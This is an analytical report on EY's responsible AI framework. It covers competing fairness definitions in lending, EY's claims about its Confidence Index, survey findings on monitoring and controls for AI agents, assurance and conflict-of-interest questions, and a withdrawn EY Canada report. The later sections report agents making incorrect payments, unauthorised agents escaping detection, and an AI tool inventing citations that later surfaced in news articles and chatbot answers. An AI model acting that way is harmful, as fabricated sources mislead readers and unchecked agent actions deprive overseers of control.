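EY's written definition of fairness doesn't match its loan example. In the long version of the principles, EY says that group fairness "relates to equality of opportunity". It then defines group fairness as an equal probability, for protected and unprotected groups, of "being assigned to the positive predicted class". For a lender, that means approving the same share of each group. This is demographic parity, which Setiawan and Pijselman had called statistical parity:

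P(approve | woman) = P(approve | man)

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) defines statistical parity in almost the same words as EY. It separately lists equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. This is one of the two conditions for equalized odds.

A perfect model can meet one of the two definitions and fail the other. If 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 80 of the women and 60 of the men would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those 140 people.

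| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 80 of 80 | 60 of 60 | 0 points |
| Approved, of those who would default | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 0 points |
| Approved, of all applicants | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points |

The model meets equalized odds exactly and misses demographic parity by 20 points. To reach parity, the bank would have to turn away women who would repay, lend to men who would default, or both. A company using the measure in EY's loan example would call the model fair, while one using the definition in EY's principles would call it unfair.

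Real models can also meet one definition of fairness and fail another. Verma and Rubin tested a credit model on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, comparing married and divorced men with married and divorced women. It predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. It wrongly gave a bad rating to 14% of creditworthy people in each group, so it met equal opportunity. But it gave a good rating to 70% of the men with bad credit and 55% of the women with bad credit, so it failed equalized odds.

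Equalized odds seems the better default for lending, because a bank can satisfy it by predicting more accurately. But it relies on recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect unfair treatment. If a bank had charged women higher interest and more of them had defaulted as a result, a model could predict those defaults perfectly and still perpetuate the unfairness. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that no test based only on groups, predictions and outcomes can detect every difference of this kind. There are sometimes good reasons to choose parity, but EY should say which of the two it means.

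*Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, an article by Shahsavarifar for EY Canada, defines demographic parity and equal opportunity separately.

The principles also cover individual fairness, which EY links to "equality of outcomes" for similar people, though the term usually means treating similar people similarly. A second Microsoft and EY paper, *Identifying, measuring, and mitigating individual unfairness for supervised learning models* (Shahsavarifar, Chandran and colleagues, 2023), tested the usual approach on public loan data. They measured how often similar applicants got the same decision, then trained two kinds of model to be more consistent. Both improved, with a relative fall in AUC of about 3%. The gap between men and women in wrongful rejections barely changed, going from 5.28 to 5.17 percentage points in a neural network and from 5.57 to 5.94 in a model built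 from decision trees.

A bank can't assume that working on group fairness will also ensure individual fairness, or vice versa. EY sensibly advises deciding how to weigh the two for each use and documenting the reasons.

### Claims about the market

EY calls the Confidence Index the "first comprehensive scoring method in the market", five years after calling its 2019 platform a first. It also says the method is "much more advanced on coverage, depth, and rigor" than recent academic work, citing a paper by Paolo Giudici and colleagues as an example.

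The claim about coverage is plausible. A later paper, *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (Babaei and Giudici, 2025), measures four qualities (sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability), while EY has eight principles. But Babaei and Giudici published their measures as open-source software, so anyone can run them on a model and check the results. EY treats its method of combining ratings as its intellectual property, and without the formula nobody outside EY can judge whether the method is more rigorous.

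EY also calls the index "tested and successful" and cites more than 25 peer-reviewed publications, over 50 experts, and AI risk work for five leading banks in the Americas. These credentials suggest that capable people worked on the index, but they don't show that highly rated systems cause less harm. EY doesn't name the banks or report their ratings. Its service page describes each assessment as "customizable and contextual", which helps a client but makes ratings hard to compare between companies.

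EY says its internal generative AI platform, EYQ, uses a confidence index, but it doesn't appear to have published a rating for the platform.

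## AI agents, outside assurance and a withdrawn report, 2025 to 2026

Cathy Cobey, who led EY's advisory work on trusted AI in 2018, was working in its assurance business by August 2025 and is now Global Responsible AI Leader for Assurance. According to her EY profile, her team adapts the firm's Responsible AI Framework to new kinds of system, including AI agents. An agent takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. It might compare suppliers, place an order and pay the invoice.

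EY's consultants were using the framework's old name in a broader sense. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Whitt Butler, head of EY's consulting business in the Americas, said, "I see responsible AI being a component of trusted AI." He argued that companies need a wider "trust framework" before they can use AI on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Trusted AI moves from compliance talk to operating reality* (2026), which reports the interview, discloses that EY sponsored the segment but had no editorial control.

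Butler's wider framework is mostly about getting people to use AI. He and his colleague Kapish Vanvaria, who leads risk consulting, wanted legal, security, compliance and product staff to work together from the design stage so that employees and customers would have confidence in the result. This advice is reasonable but hard to test. In 2018, "Trusted AI" meant five attributes, which a reviewer could at least go through one by one.

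### Controls for agents

EY doesn't appear to have published a version of its nine principles for agents. The closest thing is the "agentic chain of control", a term from a survey it released with Oxford Economics on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) explains that an organisation has this chain if it can monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them. Suppose an agent pays the same invoice twice. Monitoring would record both payments, detection would flag the second, and recovery would mean stopping the agent and getting the money back.

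Much of this is the "vigilant supervision" of 2018 under a new name, but speed matters more with agents. EY's sample schedule for the Confidence Index calls for monthly monitoring of high-risk systems. An agent that makes 500 payments a day could make 15,000 between two checks. Cobey now stresses continuous automated monitoring, which suits agents much better.

The chain covers how to notice and repair mistakes, but not what an agent may do or who is responsible for a contract it signs. These questions matter now because 41% of the organisations in the survey let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

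### What EY's surveys can show

The December survey covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Only 6%, or about 105, said their organisations had the full chain of control. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the chain said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The true gap could be wider, because an organisation with poor monitoring won't know about the mistakes it missed.

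But organisations with the chain were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). Better controls may therefore lead to more risk-taking. If a company caught 90% of errors instead of 80% but had its agents make three times as many decisions, it would have 50% more uncaught errors, assuming the agents' error rate stayed the same.

EY titled its press release *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). The title is accurate, since 64% of respondents with connected controls named savings of time or money on tasks as a leading benefit, against 39% of the others. As EconoTimes points out, this doesn't show that the controls caused the savings. Companies with more experience of agents could easily have both connected controls and greater savings.

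The same problem affects an earlier survey, from October 2025, in which EY (2025) questioned 975 executives in 21 countries. The executives had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with annual revenue above US$1 billion. Respondents whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. EY's release doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 34% could mean, for example, 67% of companies with monitoring compared with 50% of those without. A well-run company might have good monitoring and growing revenue without either causing the other, and a growing company has more money to spend on monitoring.

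There is also a reason to doubt what these executives said about their own controls. They reported that their companies had put in place seven of ten responsible AI measures on average. Yet when EY asked them to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. And 99% of the companies reported losing money because of AI risks, so the survey can't separate good governance from bad by asking who had a loss. (EY's release also gives two versions of the fieldwork, July and August or August and September, and of the number of executive roles, 10 or 11.)

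On 15 September 2026, EY (2026) announced a survey under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight. Neely (2026), an Australian governance adviser, gives the main results in a short commentary, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*. EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, and 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. At least 24% therefore had a policy but said they could not detect such agents.

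The 26% figure would have a margin of error of about six points even if EY had picked the 202 respondents at random. It could also be too low, since a company that wrongly believes it can find every agent counts as able to do so. Neely says the survey covered companies valued above US$1 billion, while EconoTimes says it covered companies with annual revenue of at least US$1 billion.

Other results suggest that companies often ignore their policies. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of respondents knew of their organisation bypassing governance to deploy AI faster. About half of the companies using agents had not adapted their governance to them. According to Neely, 92% of companies that put AI through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment.

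That last result helps anyone who sells such reviews. Jackson and McLain (2026), who both lead AI work in EY's assurance business, presented the survey on EY's website in *AI governance has entered its next phase*. The finding may well be true, but it isn't evidence that a company needs an outside firm, because an internal team can also run a formal review. None of these surveys tests whether companies that follow EY's nine principles do better than companies that follow someone else's.

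### Three kinds of assessment

EY made its fullest case for outside examination in August 2025, in a policy paper with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). Cobey is one of the authors. EY's *AI assessments* sorts the field into three types:

- A governance assessment examines whether an organisation has the right policies, processes and people to manage an AI system.
- A conformity assessment determines whether a system complies with laws, regulations, standards or other policy requirements.
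- A performance assessment measures how well a system does its main job, including its accuracy, reliability and freedom from discrimination.

The types can overlap. If a company uses AI to shortlist job applicants in New York City, a governance assessor would ask who is responsible for the tool and who deals with complaints. A conformity assessor would check whether the company had met Local Law 144, which requires an independent third party to audit the tool for bias. That audit is itself a performance assessment, because the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity.

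EY's principles are most useful for governance assessments. An assessor can ask for the name of a system's owner, or for the written record that EY wants when a team trades one principle against another. For a performance assessment, the principles help the assessor decide what to measure, but they don't supply a pass mark. They add least to a conformity assessment of legal compliance, because the assessor needs the text of the law. A company could adopt the nine principles as internal policy and ask an assessor to check its compliance with them, but the assessor would have to interpret their wording.

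EY warns in its paper that broad terms such as "fairness", "trustworthiness" and "transparency" are ambiguous unless they are defined more specifically, and that vague criteria can make assurance difficult. Fairness and transparency are two of EY's own nine principles, and EY's two definitions of fairness are an example of this ambiguity.

According to the paper, suitable criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. In its worked case, EY uses ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as the benchmark instead of EY's own principles. The assurance provider works under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's assurance standard. A public benchmark is the better choice because a rival firm could repeat the examination and outsiders can look up what the company had to do.

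Even a good benchmark has limits, since a company could have an excellent management system and still run a poor model. EY also acknowledges that a model's results can drift until an old assessment becomes misleading, and that varying outputs make tests hard to reproduce. Both problems are worse for agents. For example, if a company connects a purchasing agent to its bank account a week after an assessment, the agent can do things the assessor never examined.

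EY has a commercial interest in AI assessments. Knowles (2025), in *EY & ACCA urge trustworthy AI with robust assessment frameworks*, quotes Marie-Laure Delarue, EY's global head of assurance, on "a growing demand for trust services that align with EY's existing capabilities". The paper also recommends that assessors follow recognised professional standards, and its main examples are standards that accountants already use. These impose obligations on evidence and ethics, but they don't guarantee that an accountant can tell whether a model is safe, and EY accepts that assessors also need technical knowledge of AI.

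### Outside auditors for AI companies

The US government encouraged this market in autumn 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

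EY responded quickly, publishing *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) on 1 October. The paper, subtitled "trust must now be proven", recommends governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. A month later, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) urged company boards to oversee AI more actively.

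The demand for proof is a change from 2018, when independent audits were only one of the practices EY recommended. But according to Reuters, the minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors can use that month to plan, but they can't judge compliance until the standards exist.

EY doesn't appear to have announced an appointment by any of the six. Most of its clients are outside the Accord, and whether they get outside assurance still depends largely on their own choice, local law or pressure from customers and investors.

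### Designing controls and attesting to them

Richard Jackson, who leads AI in EY's assurance business, and Megan Duggan, a partner in risk consulting, co-wrote both of EY's autumn papers. EY is thus offering the same readers help with building controls and an independent opinion on whether controls work.

EY would have a conflict of interest if it did both consulting and assurance work for one client. Suppose a bank pays EY to design the controls for an agent that approves loans, then asks EY to report on those controls to investors. The assurance team would be examining its colleagues' work. Finding a serious flaw would embarrass the firm, might expose it to a claim from the bank and could cost it future consulting fees.

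Accountants call the first part of this problem a self-review threat. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires a firm to remove a threat to its independence, reduce it to an acceptable level with safeguards, or turn the work down. EY notes that ISAE 3000 also requires assurance providers to follow ethical rules, including rules against conflicts of interest.

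Separate teams are a common safeguard, but they help little when the firm is mainly examining its own design. The bank would do better to hire one firm to design the controls and another to examine them. The IESBA code is stricter if EY also audits the accounts of a listed bank. EY then can't sell the bank any service that might lead EY to review its own work in that audit, so it couldn't design controls over loan figures that end up in the accounts.

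These rules apply client by client, so EY may advise one bank and examine another, even if both use controls based on EY's principles. EY would then have a reason to judge favorably a design it had recommended elsewhere. A public standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since large firms help write the standards too. Cobey's EY profile mentions her work on several committees that develop industry and regulatory standards for AI.

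Auditors' own use of AI also raises questions about independence. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance in November 2026 on staying independent when firms use technology, including AI. If a client prepared figures with its auditor's software and the auditor then checked them with the same software, the check could miss errors the software had introduced.

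EY has a direct stake in such guidance. ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) describes how the firm has introduced agents across its global audit work while keeping humans in the loop. That safeguard depends on people checking what the AI produces, and a public case at EY's Canadian firm earlier that year had shown people failing to do so.

### The EY Canada report

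In late 2025 EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. It credited two partners and a senior manager. In May 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of the report. The investigation lists sources attributed to Forbes, McKinsey, Gartner and *Wired* that GPTZero's staff could not find.

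Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes 16 of the 27 citations as "fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken web pages". The usual summary, that all 16 were fabricated, is slightly too strong, because a broken link can come from a real article that has moved or disappeared. GPTZero concedes this for one of the items it labels "hallucinated".

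The Australian Computer Society (ACS) gives a higher figure, more than 70% of the citations, but 16 out of 27 is only 59%. The higher number may come from a different measure. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes the subject line of GPTZero's press release, which called the report "72% AI-generated". Going Concern wanted to check the report, but EY had already taken it down.

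GPTZero had a product to promote, but readers could find some of the errors without its software. The report first valued all loyalty points worldwide at US$200 billion and said 30% to 50% went unused. Six pages later it gave US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would put the total at US$400 billion or more. For the second figure it cited a McKinsey report that, according to GPTZero, doesn't exist. GPTZero traced the citation to a post on a financial technology site from six months earlier.

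The errors also spread beyond the report. GPTZero found material from it in a *Canberra Times* article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, and in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

EY removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. It also restated its "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI" and said the report was not connected to work for any client. That is a fair distinction, but according to International Accounting Bulletin, EY consultants in Canada had used the report to promote their cybersecurity services.

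The report nominally met much of EY's accountability principle, which calls for unambiguous ownership, because three people had put their names to it. Their ownership evidently didn't lead to adequate checking. A tool that invents references also fails the reliability principle if its users expect real ones. EY's statement doesn't identify the tool, so the fault can't be attributed to EYQ, the firm's internal system. The systems view of 2018 counts the people who operate and use a system as part of it, so by that standard the failure belongs to the whole process, including the people who approved the report.

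The withdrawn report doesn't show whether EY's client work has similar errors. GPTZero was scanning consulting firms' public reports for false citations and chose this one because it had many, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is at EY. A marketing report may also get much less review than an audit file or a paid study. Outsiders rarely see client work and can't check its references, so they also have little basis for concluding that it is free of such errors.

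EY was not alone. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, counted PwC as the fourth of the Big Four to be caught, after it published reports in the Middle East that cited invented sources. Deloitte's problems involved clients. It partly refunded the Australian government for a report with fabricated references, as ACS notes, and corrected another report for a Canadian province. EY doesn't appear to have published the results of its own review, so it isn't clear which check failed in Canada or whether the firm has since changed its procedures.
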